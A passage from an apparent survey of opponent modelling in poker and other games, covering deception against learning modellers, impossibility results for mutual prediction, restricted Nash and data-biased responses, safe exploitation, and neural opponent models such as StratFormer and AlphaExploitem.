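| Modeller | Deceiver as nit | Deceiver as maniac | Deceiver's total | Total from equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to its model from the start | 100 hands, −16.7 | 50 hands, +25.0 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| Plays equilibrium for 100 hands, then replies | 100 hands, +5.6 | 50 hands, +25.0 | +30.6 | +8.3 |
| Plays equilibrium for 50 hands, then replies and stops learning | 50 hands, +2.8 | 150 hands, +75.0 | +77.8 | +11.1 |

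A deceiver loses exactly as much while teaching the first modeller as it gains later, but it loses nothing while teaching the other two, because a nit loses nothing extra to an equilibrium strategy. A cautious opening phase, in which the modeller watches before exploiting, therefore lets a deceiver mislead it without losing anything extra. Hoehn's program used this kind of schedule when it explored with an equilibrium strategy, and so did Ganzfried and Sandholm's.

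The first modeller can also be exploited if the match continues. After 150 hands its estimates are at one third, where a single hand can change its reply. A deceiver who keeps the same count can predict that reply. The deceiver plays as a maniac for one hand, winning half a chip on average, and the modeller switches to its anti-maniac reply. The deceiver then plays as a nit for two hands, winning an average of 1/6 of a chip in each, which brings the estimates back to one third. The cycle earns 5/18 of a chip per hand, five times the equilibrium value. Throughout, the modeller's record shows an opponent who calls with a third of queens and bluffs with a third of jacks, exactly like an equilibrium player.

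A discounted count fails in much the same way. A sequence predictor might detect the three-hand cycle, but a deceiver who knew about the predictor could choose a different pattern. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) shows how a deceiver can win nearly every round of a symmetric zero-sum game, without seeing the payoffs, against opponents with predictable habits, including those who best-respond to the record of past play.

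Teaching costs the deceiver even fewer chips when the modeller's contexts are broad. If the modeller counts small and large bluffs together, the deceiver can fold to ten one-chip bluffs and then call a 20-chip bluff. The modeller has then recorded ten folds and one call, but the deceiver is ten chips ahead.

These calculations rest on assumptions that strongly favour the deceiver. The deceiver has to know how the modeller learns, and in real poker it would also have to guess what the modeller had observed. Against a player who isn't modelling at all, playing as a nit gives up the chance to exploit that player's mistakes. A modeller can also make its replies harder to anticipate by randomising, as Thompson's response does, or limit its losses by relying less on the model.

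### Can two learners predict each other?

If both players learn and respond as well as they can, it's not obvious that either can ever predict the other. Economists have proved that prediction is possible under some assumptions but not under others. In all of these results, a strategy covers the whole series of games, including how a player reacts to everything that has happened so far.

In the positive result by Kalai and Lehrer (1993), each player starts with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies and plays a best response to it. If each prior gives the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability, however small, both players learn to predict what the other will do, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Economists call this condition on the priors a grain of truth.

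This follows from Bayes' rule. If the true strategy has a prior weight of w, the modeller gives the whole record of play at least w times its true probability. Bad predictions therefore lower the total log-likelihood by at most ln(1/w) on average, even in an endless match. With w = 1/1,000, this limit is 6.9. When the opponent has two actions, a prediction that is wrong by 20 percentage points lowers the log-likelihood by at least 0.08 on average, so the modeller can make errors that large in at most about 86 plays on average.

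*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996, published in *Econometrica* in 1997) shows why the grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. It uses matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the choices match and loses one if they don't. Suppose each player thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every time. Either player could quickly learn to predict any of these strategies, and should then act on the prediction, for example by playing heads once the opponent seems to play only heads. But that way of playing is not one of the three strategies, so neither player has considered the strategy the other ends up using.

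A longer list doesn't help if it treats both players alike and includes simple variations of every strategy on it. Nachbar calls such a list neutral. For any non-random strategy on the first player's list, a neutral list for the second player contains a strategy that mismatches it every time, so the first player always loses. A first player who could learn to predict that second strategy would not keep losing to it, because tossing a coin guarantees an average of zero. The original strategy therefore can't be a best response. The argument also covers randomised strategies, because a randomised strategy is a best response only if every non-random strategy it might produce is one too.

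Nachbar proves that in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs over a neutral list make every strategy on it predictable and also make some strategy on it a best response. He proves the same for a wider class of games, in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, if the players care little enough about future payoffs. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises the theorem. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, responds that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. With that weaker requirement, players can learn an equilibrium in many of the same games, including coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices.

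Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that each player is slightly unsure what the other wants, but make no assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn. The players start with a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium uses every action. Before the first play, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, and each player sees only their own payoffs. Both players then maximise their expected payoffs exactly and learn only from each other's actions.

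Suppose the first player predicts tails and therefore plays tails. A second player who predicts well will foresee this and play heads, so the first prediction was wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a player who maximises exactly randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. The payoffs come from a continuous distribution, and after any finite record a player can have made only finitely many different predictions, so the chance of an exact tie is zero. This argument covers players who care only about the next play, and Foster and Young extend it to patient ones. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's predictions does not go to zero.

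These results do not rule out opponent modelling in practice. They concern two exact optimisers in an endless match, and don't apply to opponents who are static or who drift at random, like those in Bard and Bowling's experiment. Foster and Young's proof also fails for a player who randomises when two actions are almost equally good. And poor predictions don't have to lead to losses, since a player who tosses a coin in ordinary matching pennies breaks even on average without predicting anything.

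No modeller can predict every possible opponent. Nachbar gives a short proof using an opponent with two actions, left and right. The opponent plays left whenever the modeller gives left a probability of one half or less, and otherwise plays right. The prediction is wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time, whatever method produced it.

### Modelling the opponent's model

One way to handle a deceiver is to model what the deceiver believes about the modeller. This is recursive modelling, and it can continue without end: the first player may reason about what the second player thinks the first player thinks, and so on. In Kuhn poker, starting from a nit, each step is a best response to the one before:

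| Depth | Player | Strategy | Average result against the previous depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Second | Nit | |
| 1 | First | Bluff every jack, fold the queen to a bet | +1/6 |
| 2 | Second | Maniac | +1/2 |
| 3 | First | Never bluff, call with the queen | +1/6 |
| 4 | Second | Nit | +1/6 |

At depth 4 the reasoning returns to its starting point. A player therefore gains by being exactly one step ahead of the opponent, and thinking further ahead is no advantage in itself. Against someone who is simply a nit, a first player wins 1/6 of a chip per hand by stopping at depth 1 but loses 1/6 by reasoning to depth 3.

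Knowing exactly how the opponent reasons doesn't remove the regress. Nachbar recounts an argument that goes back to the economist Ken Binmore, about players who each choose by a fixed procedure that takes the other player's procedure as input. In matching pennies, no such procedure can choose a best response to every opposing procedure.

In practice, the modeller has to stop the reasoning at some depth. The simplest way is to fix the depth and assume something basic at the last level, such as an opponent who doesn't model anyone. Southey and colleagues' prior for Texas hold'em stops after one step, because it covers how the opponent thinks the modeller plays but not what that belief is based on. The modeller can also treat the depth as unknown and use the record of play to update the probability of each possible depth.

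Suppose the first player thinks the opponent is either a nit at depth 0 or a maniac at depth 2. As in the example of Bayesian policy reuse, the depth-1 reply is better if the probability of the nit is above two thirds, and the depth-3 reply is better below that. At exactly two thirds, both replies lose 1/18 of a chip per hand, the value of the game. An opponent who picks a style at random before each hand, the nit with probability two thirds and the maniac with probability one third, calls with a third of queens and bluffs with a third of jacks. This is Kuhn's equilibrium strategy, and against it the first player gains nothing by reasoning to depth 3 instead of depth 1.

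## How much should the agent stake on its prediction?

An agent that plays a best response relies completely on its model. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the first player should bluff with the jack if the opponent calls with a queen less than a third of the time, and otherwise check.

The best response is to bluff with every jack whenever the estimated calling rate is below one third, however small the gap. At an estimate of 30%, the agent expects each bluff to gain only 0.05 chips compared with checking. If the rate is really 50%, each bluff loses 0.25 chips, and if the opponent starts calling with every queen, it loses a whole chip. Errors of this size are common in short records. An opponent who calls with half of all queens has a 17% chance of calling with three or fewer out of ten.

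Larger games contain many close decisions like this one. At equilibrium, several actions often have the same value, and even a tiny predicted weakness makes one of them the best response. A best response to a nearly perfect player can therefore be very extreme. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) compared responses to several opponents in Leduc hold'em. The best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium was the most exploitable and could lose 3.01 chips per hand.

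Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how a best response to one opponent performs against others. They modelled seven programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em, typically from five million hands each, and computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of the game. Each response beat the program it was designed for but usually lost to the others. The best response to a weak program called A60 lost 0.70 small bets per hand to another weak program, A80, which is almost as much as the 0.75 it would have lost by folding every hand.

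### Restricted Nash response

One compromise is to choose the most profitable strategy among those that lose no more than a fixed amount in the worst case. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed this in 2004, but the calculation was feasible only for very small games such as rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues found a more practical method, the restricted Nash response. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy. The agent doesn't know which applies in a given hand. The solution ranges from an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 to a best response to the model at p = 1.

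Suppose the model is a second player in Kuhn poker who calls with every queen but never bluffs with the jack. When free to choose, the opponent can do the opposite. Its overall calling rate with the queen can then fall as low as p, and its overall bluffing rate can rise as high as 1 − p. Giving up bluffs with the jack is profitable if the calling rate is above one third, which is certain only if p is above one third. Folding queens to a bet is profitable if the bluffing rate is below one third, which is certain only if p is above two thirds. The restricted response therefore changes in two steps:

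| p | First player's strategy | Chips per hand against the modelled player | Chips per hand in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Bets every king, never bluffs, calls with two thirds of queens | +1/18 | −1/9 |
| Above 2/3 | Bets every king, never bluffs, folds every queen | +1/6 | −1/3 |

The middle strategy captures half of the available gain with a fifth of the best response's exploitability. An agent could also limit its risk by tossing a weighted coin before each hand to choose between the best response and equilibrium play. If it chose the best response a fifth of the time, it would be as exploitable as the middle strategy, but it would gain only 2/45 of a chip per hand over equilibrium play, compared with 5/45 for the middle strategy. The middle strategy, a restricted response, gains more because it exploits only the weakness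 that it can exploit without becoming much more exploitable itself.

The trade-off is less favourable against a nit, who never calls with the queen or bluffs with the jack. Each chip of extra profit exposes the first player to a possible loss of two, so the restricted response jumps from equilibrium play to the full best response at p = 2/3.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less can win more against the model. Let r be the restricted response, ε its exploitability, m the model, v the value of the game, and u(r, m) the average payoff of r against m. When the opponent is free, it does as much damage to r as possible. The payoff of r in the modified game is therefore

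p × u(r, m) + (1 − p) × (v − ε).

Another strategy s with exploitability of at most ε would earn at least p × u(s, m) + (1 − p) × (v − ε) against the same opponent. Because r is a best response to that opponent, s cannot earn more than r, so u(s, m) cannot exceed u(r, m).

In their hold'em experiment, the researchers chose p separately for each model so that the response's exploitability was about 0.1 small bets per hand. The table shows winnings in the same unit. The "worst other result" columns give each response's worst result against any of the other six programs or a near-equilibrium player.

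| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium play against it | Best response against it | Worst other result | Restricted response against it | Worst other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (Sparbot) | 0.036 | 0.137 | −0.231 | 0.085 | −0.023 |
| PsOpti6 | 0.123 | 0.330 | −0.097 | 0.234 | −0.028 |
| A60 | 0.093 | 2.170 | −0.701 | 0.582 | −0.045 |
| A80 | 0.041 | 1.048 | −0.557 | 0.293 | −0.029 |
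| S1239 | 0.070 | 0.106 | −0.089 | 0.111 | −0.020 |
| S1399 | 0.068 | 0.118 | −0.109 | 0.112 | −0.024 |
| S2298 | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.050 | 0.031 | −0.011 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the profit available from A60 and A80, but still won about six or seven times as much from them as near-equilibrium play did. Their winnings also fell less than those of best responses when the model was slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 came from the same equilibrium calculation, stopped at different points. The best response to S1399 won 0.075 from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 itself. Using the restricted response to S1399 instead of the one to S1239 reduced the winnings from S1239 only from 0.111 to 0.105.

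No rule determines how much exploitability is acceptable. Davis (2015) points out that exploitability does not account for how likely the worst case is and can be a poor guide to results against actual opponents. None of the restricted responses in the table lost even half of the 0.1 small bets a perfect opponent could have won from them.

### Trusting some parts of the model more than others

A single value of p applies to the whole model, although an agent may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows that this causes problems when observations are limited. The opponent in the study was an over-aggressive program that could lose at most 0.028 small bets per hand to strategies in its simplified game.

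Even with a million observed hands, raising p increased the winnings against the model but eventually reduced them against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the responses more exploitable and less profitable. Records of the program playing against itself were useless because they left out many situations, and the model filled the gaps by assuming that the program always called.

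A data-biased response gives each information set its own level of confidence, P. The opponent's probability of taking an action there is

P × (model's probability) + (1 − P) × (probability the opponent chooses freely).

P is zero in situations the agent has never observed, so the agent prepares for the worst-case opponent instead of relying on a default. This might have prevented the costly bluff in hand 1,006.

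Johanson and Bowling tried several rules for setting P from n, the number of observations. One rule gave full confidence after a single observation, and its responses still did worse against the real program when the maximum confidence was high. Three more gradual rules avoided this problem:

- no confidence before the tenth observation, then full confidence
- confidence that rises in equal steps over the first ten observations
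- confidence of n/(s + n), with s = 1

The second of these produced useful responses even from records of self-play. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, it gained very little, but it also became only slightly more exploitable, as long as the maximum confidence was below 1. In these tests, the agent could see all the cards after every hand, including folded ones.

Smoothing also gives the observed frequency a weight of n/(s + n) when the prior is worth s imaginary observations. It gives the remaining weight to a prior strategy, while a data-biased response gives that weight to the opponent's choice that hurts the agent most. Johanson and Bowling prove that a data-biased response with this weighting is the best strategy for an agent that wants to be safe against every independent Dirichlet prior worth at most s observations.

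For example, suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has seen the opponent fold the queen to every one of n bets. The model estimates that the opponent calls with the queen at a rate of zero, but the worst rate the agent has to consider is s/(s + n). Bluffing with the jack is worthwhile if this rate is below one third, which means n must be more than 2s. The agent therefore starts bluffing after three folds if s = 1, and after eleven if s = 5.

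### Choosing a reply without a model

Each restricted response in the hold'em experiment took up to a day to compute, which is too slow for an agent that has just met its opponent. Johanson and colleagues therefore also prepared four responses in advance and let the agent choose among them based on their results. The agent used UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each response's average payoff and picks the response with the highest total. The bonus is larger for responses the agent has rarely tried, so the agent doesn't abandon a good one after a few unlucky hands.

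In matches of 1,000 hands against the four programs the agent had prepared for, a portfolio of best responses won more on average than near-equilibrium play. All of that advantage came from one very weak program, A80, and the agent did worse than near-equilibrium play against the other three. A portfolio of restricted responses won less from A80 but didn't lose to any of the four. Against two programs developed by other teams, BluffBot and Monash, the restricted responses won more than near-equilibrium play, while the best responses did poorly.

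Bard and colleagues developed this approach further in their 2013 work, described earlier, and called it implicit modelling. The agent prepares its replies before the match, so it has time to make them robust.

An agent can learn faster if each hand provides a score for every reply, including the ones it didn't use. It knows how likely each reply was to take the actions it actually took, so it can multiply the payoff by

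(probability of those actions under the reply) / (probability under the strategy played).

Suppose the agent bluffs with half of its jacks in Kuhn poker. In one hand it bluffs and wins a chip, and in another it checks and loses one. A reply that always bluffs scores +2 for the first hand and 0 for the second, an average of +1. A reply that never bluffs scores 0 and −2, an average of −1. Averaged over many hands, these scores are correct, but they become very noisy if the agent rarely takes the actions that a reply would take.

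The portfolio also limits how much the agent can win. If none of the replies in it suits the opponent, the agent can identify the least bad one but cannot build a better one.

### Can exploitation be risk-free on average?

A restricted response limits the average loss relative to equilibrium play but doesn't rule it out. In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm stated that no agent can deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game on average. They considered an agent that is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 plays of a game with value zero. It isn't safe for this agent to risk up to $1 in each of the remaining plays, because the opponent may have been playing an equilibrium strategy, in which case the $50 was luck.

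A player that gambles with lucky winnings can lose money on average, because good and bad luck cancel out over many matches but the gambling losses remain. In rock-paper-scissors at $1 per throw, an equilibrium player will be at least $5 ahead after 50 throws about 22% of the time, whoever the opponent is, and at least $5 behind equally often. If the player then risks $5 whenever it is at least that far ahead, and the opponent is good enough to win it, the player loses an average of about $1.10 per match.

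Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, then showed that their earlier claim was too general. An agent can exploit its opponent safely in games where the opponent can make a mistake called a gift, which is a strategy that at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies beats by more than the value of the game. The agent can keep a running total of what these gifts were worth on average, and risk at most that amount on exploitation. If the opponent gives no gifts, the total stays at zero and the agent never deviates from equilibrium.

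In rock-paper-scissors there are no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy ties on average with every opponent. The 2011 claim is therefore correct for that game. Kuhn poker does have gifts. Suppose the first player uses the equilibrium strategy that bets every king and a third of jacks, and calls with two thirds of queens after checking. The second player's choices then have the following average costs, given what that player knows at the time:

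| Second player's choice | Average cost in chips | Can the first player see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the jack | 1 | Yes |
| Checks the king after a check | 0.4 | Yes |
| Folds the king to a bet | 3 | No |
| Calls or folds to a bet with the queen | 0 | Only the calls |
| Bets or checks the jack after a check | 0 | Not if the first player folds to the bet |

The value of a gift depends little on who wins the hand. If the first player bets a king three times and the opponent calls each time with the queen, the first player wins six chips but receives no gift. If the first player checks a queen and the opponent checks a king, the first player loses a chip but can add 0.4 to the total. The opponent should have bet the king, because the first player would often have called.

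When cards stay hidden, the agent also can't always tell whether it has received a gift. If it bets with the jack and the opponent folds, the opponent may have held the king, which would make the fold a gift worth three chips, or the queen, which would make it worth nothing. To be certain of its guarantee, the agent has to assume the opponent held the queen.

This approach doesn't help against the nit, whose mistakes aren't gifts. A best response would win 2/9 of a chip per hand more than equilibrium play, but the nit never makes a choice with a cost in the table, so the first player never builds up anything to risk. An opponent who occasionally calls with the jack would give the first player something to risk. The best response to the nit has an exploitability of 4/9 of a chip per hand, so one such call would cover the risk of using it for two hands.

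Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where the agent typically knows the equilibrium in advance. In large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, programs can compute only approximate equilibria, which may lose a little to a strong opponent. Jeary and Turrini extend safe exploitation to agents that start from such an approximation.

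### Exploiting opponents in large games

Modern poker programs usually solve the remaining part of the game, called a subgame, as a hand develops, rather than computing a complete strategy in detail beforehand. Adding an opponent model to subgame solving is risky because the model also determines which hands the opponent is likely to hold when the subgame begins. An opponent who plays differently from the model may reach the subgame with quite different hands, and the agent's solution may be very weak against them.

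*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022) introduced a method that can be set anywhere between safe play and full exploitation in each subgame. It limits how exploitable the resulting strategy is, and it can use an updated opponent model without recomputing a strategy for the whole game. The limit loosens as the agent gives the model more weight and as the opponent's estimated play moves further from equilibrium, and beyond a certain point there is no guarantee.

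*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) objects that this method may not always keep the agent safe or increase its winnings. It argues for a more realistic standard, which requires only that adapting to an opponent does not make a program more exploitable, since programs for large games are somewhat exploitable anyway.

Many programs save further time by looking only a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reach. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, combined this kind of search with the restricted Nash response. To preserve that response's protection, the agent must keep the earlier parts of the hand in the calculation, so that the free opponent can deviate there too. The calculation therefore gets longer with every step, which is manageable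 in poker but impractical in games with many moves. A version without the protection won significantly more from SlumBot, a no-limit hold'em program, than an earlier method of approximating best responses did.

The value estimates in this method assume that both players play well after the last move the agent considers, so the method can't exploit later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives an example from Battleships, played with one single-square ship on a board of four squares. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the agent should hide its ship there. The method did no better than equilibrium play when it looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, and found the right square only when it looked three ahead.

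Their own method finds it by looking one move ahead. At the end of the search, each player chooses a strategy for the rest of the game from a small portfolio, and the agent estimates the payoff of each pair of choices by sampling. In the part of the calculation where the opponent follows the model, the model replaces the opponent's portfolio. This lets the agent estimate how much it can gain from the opponent's later mistakes.

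In Leduc hold'em, the researchers tested an opponent who never bets or calls before the shared card appears, and never checks or folds afterwards. The new method won 2.3 chips per hand, compared with 1.0 for the older one. Against a variant that folds in the second round when it can no longer raise, the new method won 4.2 and the older one again won 1.0. The difference was much smaller against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, where the new method won 2.54 and the older one won 2.48.

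These Leduc results are for p = 1, which gives no protection against a wrong model. At lower values of p, the new method generally balanced profit and risk better than the older one. But even at the safest settings it could not produce an unexploitable strategy, because its portfolio contained only two strategies, one very passive and one very aggressive.

### Checking the reply before playing it

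Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (July 2026), measures the risk of each new strategy before the agent uses it. They tested it in games small enough for the agent to compute exploitability exactly.

The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action in 12 broad groups of situations. It keeps a confidence interval around each frequency. Like Lindon and Malek's test, these intervals stay valid however often the agent checks them. The agent treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval is more than ten percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. If the estimates meet the method's assumptions, the chance of any false alarm during a match against a static opponent is at most 5%.

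The agent then assumes the smallest deviation from equilibrium that the interval allows. For example, if the equilibrium frequency of calling is 30% and the interval runs from 50% to 70%, the agent assumes that the opponent calls 20 percentage points too often, rather than the 30 points implied by the middle of the interval.

At fixed points in the match, the agent computes a restricted response to this model, then computes the response's exploitability, which is the most any opponent could win against it. If the exploitability is within a set budget, the agent plays the response and tries a higher p. Otherwise it rejects the response and tries a lower p. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but can't make the agent more exploitable than the budget allows.

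The main test used 24 static opponents in Leduc hold'em, with 800-hand matches and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half the opponents made one or two clear blunders, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The table shows each method's average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy it used.

| Method | Gain in chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
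|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of all hands, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium play until test hands prove a weakness profitable | 0.034 | No limit |

A fixed p of 0.5 gained 92% as much as adjusting p during the match, but it was not guaranteed to stay within the budget. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

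Li and Huang also tested opponents who knew the agent's strategy. One played a best response to it in every hand. The agent's average loss never exceeded 0.063 chips in any hand, while a version with no budget lost 1.79 per hand. Another played badly at first as a trap, then switched to a best response. It won 0.009 chips per hand from the agent and 1.25 from the version with no budget.

The budget offers a weaker guarantee than safe exploitation based on gifts. With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, an agent could lose an average of up to 120 chips more than an equilibrium player over 800 hands. In return, the agent can exploit mistakes that are not gifts.

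Proving that a weakness exists takes a lot of data. Li and Huang estimate that the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time rather than 10%. An 800-hand match provided between 40 and 155 observations per group. In a separate test with the 12 opponents who deviated slightly everywhere, the agent began exploiting one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

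An agent can also fail to exploit large mistakes if they are rare. In tests on a version of Leduc hold'em with five card ranks, the agent faced three opponents who blundered in a situation that seldom arose. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand more than equilibrium play. After 800 hands, the agent still had too few observations to confirm the mistake, so it gained nothing.

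The safety check is fast in Leduc hold'em, taking about three milliseconds compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the restricted response. But it has to search the entire game tree, which is impossible in Texas hold'em. Li and Huang suggest replacing it with a reliable approximation, but leave this to future work.

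## Can a neural network or language model recognise an opponent from its history?

In 2000, the Alberta group gave Poki, the successor to Loki, a small neural network that predicted an opponent's next action. The network took a short list of numbers describing the situation and returned the probabilities of a fold, a call and a raise. It learned from the past actions of the player it was predicting, so it needed a fairly long record of that player. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, followed in 2017 and 2018. Murgoci and colleagues point out that these networks still worked from summary statistics instead of the hands themselves.

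Newer systems do most of their learning before the match. Researchers assemble a pool of opponents with different strategies, have the network play many hands against them, and adjust its weights until it predicts or replies well. During a match, the weights stay fixed and the history of play is part of the network's input. The network has to learn during training which predictions or replies suit which histories, because no separate step compares the history with stored profiles.

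### StratFormer

Caen and colleagues built StratFormer for Leduc hold'em. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a sequence and can use any earlier item when it processes a new one. Each item in StratFormer's sequence describes one decision by either player, using 25 numbers:

- Nine describe the hand from StratFormer's side, such as its own card, the shared card, the size of the pot and any opponent's card revealed at a showdown.
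- One marks whose decision it is.
- Fifteen are the opponent's running frequencies of folding, calling and raising in five contexts: all decisions, the first round, the second round, decisions facing a raise, and decisions not facing one.

More than half of the input therefore consists of frequencies much like Loki's. The sequence can cover about 375 hands. For each decision, the network outputs either probabilities for its own action or a prediction of the opponent's action.

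StratFormer first learned to imitate an equilibrium strategy, then trained in two phases. In the modelling phase, it played the equilibrium strategy with 15% random actions and learned to predict the opponent's actions. This phase ended when the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the opponent's actual action, fell below 0.65. Giving three actions equal probability would give a loss of 1.10.

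In the exploitation phase, the network learned to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and a best response to the current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play was

0.35 × (1 − ε/0.40), but never below zero,

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. An opponent with ε = 0.20 gave a weight of 17.5%, and any opponent above 0.40 gave zero. StratFormer never received ε as an input, so it had to learn from the history how far to move away from equilibrium.

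The researchers created six types of opponent by shifting the equilibrium's action probabilities, for example towards raising for the maniac. They changed only decisions where the equilibrium randomises. Since an equilibrium strategy randomises only between equally good actions, equilibrium play wins nothing from any of these opponents on average. They trained StratFormer on 50 opponents of varying strength, then tested it on 12 others, two strengths of each type, and compared it with an equilibrium player on the same deals. The gains below are in big blinds per hand.

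| Opponent type | Exploitability, milder version | Gain | Exploitability, stronger version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Over-caller | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Loose-aggressive | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Tight-passive | 0.33 | +0.071 | 0.53 | +0.046 |
| Nit | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.48 | +0.084 |
| Maniac | 0.46 | +0.173 | 1.26 | +0.821 |
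| Average | 0.29 | −0.004 | 0.62 | +0.216 |

The average gain across all 12 opponents was 0.106, a little under a quarter of what best responses would have gained. Most of that gain came from the stronger maniac, and without that opponent the average is 0.041. Against the milder versions, StratFormer did no better overall than equilibrium play.

The network did worst against the milder over-caller. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too often against a player who rarely folds. They conclude that the network has to learn both to predict an opponent accurately and to turn that prediction into a good reply.

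Against an equilibrium player, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play. A version that imitated best responses throughout, without separate phases, gained a similar 0.102 on average but lost 0.101 to the equilibrium player in a shorter test. The researchers call StratFormer's small loss near-equilibrium safety, but playing an equilibrium opponent is a weak test of safety that even the nit in Kuhn poker would pass.

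### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci and colleagues give AlphaExploitem the raw record of every completed hand, including both players' actions and all the cards revealed, instead of running frequencies. One transformer condenses each hand into a short list of numbers, and a second combines these lists into a summary of the session. Other parts of the network process the current cards and betting. The output is a probability for each of AlphaExploitem's own actions, so the network makes no explicit prediction about the opponent.

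The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the network plays hands and its weights change to make the more profitable actions more likely. This requires no best-response calculation. It played against three groups of opponents:

- a league of its strongest earlier versions
- a wider collection of earlier versions, including ones with obvious weaknesses
- weak players written by hand as tables of action probabilities, seven for Kuhn poker and eight for Leduc hold'em

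The hand-written Kuhn players include the nit, calling station, maniac and jack-bettor from the first section's library. For testing, the researchers wrote seven more players for Kuhn poker and 12 more for Leduc hold'em. The new Leduc players include a milder maniac, a player who never folds, and a player who bluffs without a pair but usually checks or calls with a pair.

The next table shows average winnings in chips per hand. The "history hidden" column gives results for the same trained network with all earlier hands removed from its input.

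| Opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding the history cut the winnings by about half in Leduc hold'em and by more in Kuhn poker. Part of this drop could have occurred because the network was unprepared to play without a history. However, a network trained only against its own league, without access to earlier hands, won about 0.5 chips from the Leduc training opponents, close to the 0.54 in the table for the network with its history hidden. The loss of the history therefore seems to account for most of the drop.

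### Generative Best Response

To search ahead in an imperfect-information game, a program must guess what the opponent holds. In a small game, it can list every possibility and calculate the probability of each. This is impractical in the full version of Deal or No Deal, the bargaining game described earlier, where the players make up to ten alternating proposals and the first player has about 10¹³ information sets.

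Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, introduced Generative Best Response for such games. At each decision, it simulates many possible continuations. Each simulation begins by sampling the opponent's private valuation and then the opponent's strategy, using the identity

P(valuation, strategy | observations) = P(valuation | observations) × P(strategy | valuation, observations).

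A neural network estimates the first factor. The strategy comes from a fixed population, and Bayes' rule gives the second factor exactly.

Suppose the population contains a frank bargainer and a bluffer, equally likely at first, and the opponent demands all the books. If the sampled valuation makes books valuable to the opponent, the frank bargainer would make this demand 80% of the time and the bluffer 40%, so the probability that the opponent is the frank bargainer rises to two thirds. If the valuation makes books worthless, the frank bargainer would make the demand 10% of the time and the bluffer still 40%, so that probability falls to one fifth. The simulations therefore pair most worthless-book valuations with the bluffer.

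The population can be generated automatically, starting with a player that acts at random. The procedure trains a strong reply to that player, adds the reply to the population, and repeats these steps against mixtures of the strategies found so far.

The researchers tested the sampling network against three computer opponents. At first, it did about as well as choosing valuations at random, but with more data it matched a search that used the exact probabilities.

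In addition, 129 people played 547 games for money against five agents. Four agents used the search, and one had learned by reinforcement learning alone. The items were worth a total of ten points to each player. The agent without search won the most for itself, averaging 6.50 points, compared with between 5.49 and 6.17 for the other four. One of the search agents, selected for fairness, averaged 5.98 points, while the people who played it averaged 7.39. The mean of these two scores, 6.69, was close to the 6.93 that people averaged when they played one another.

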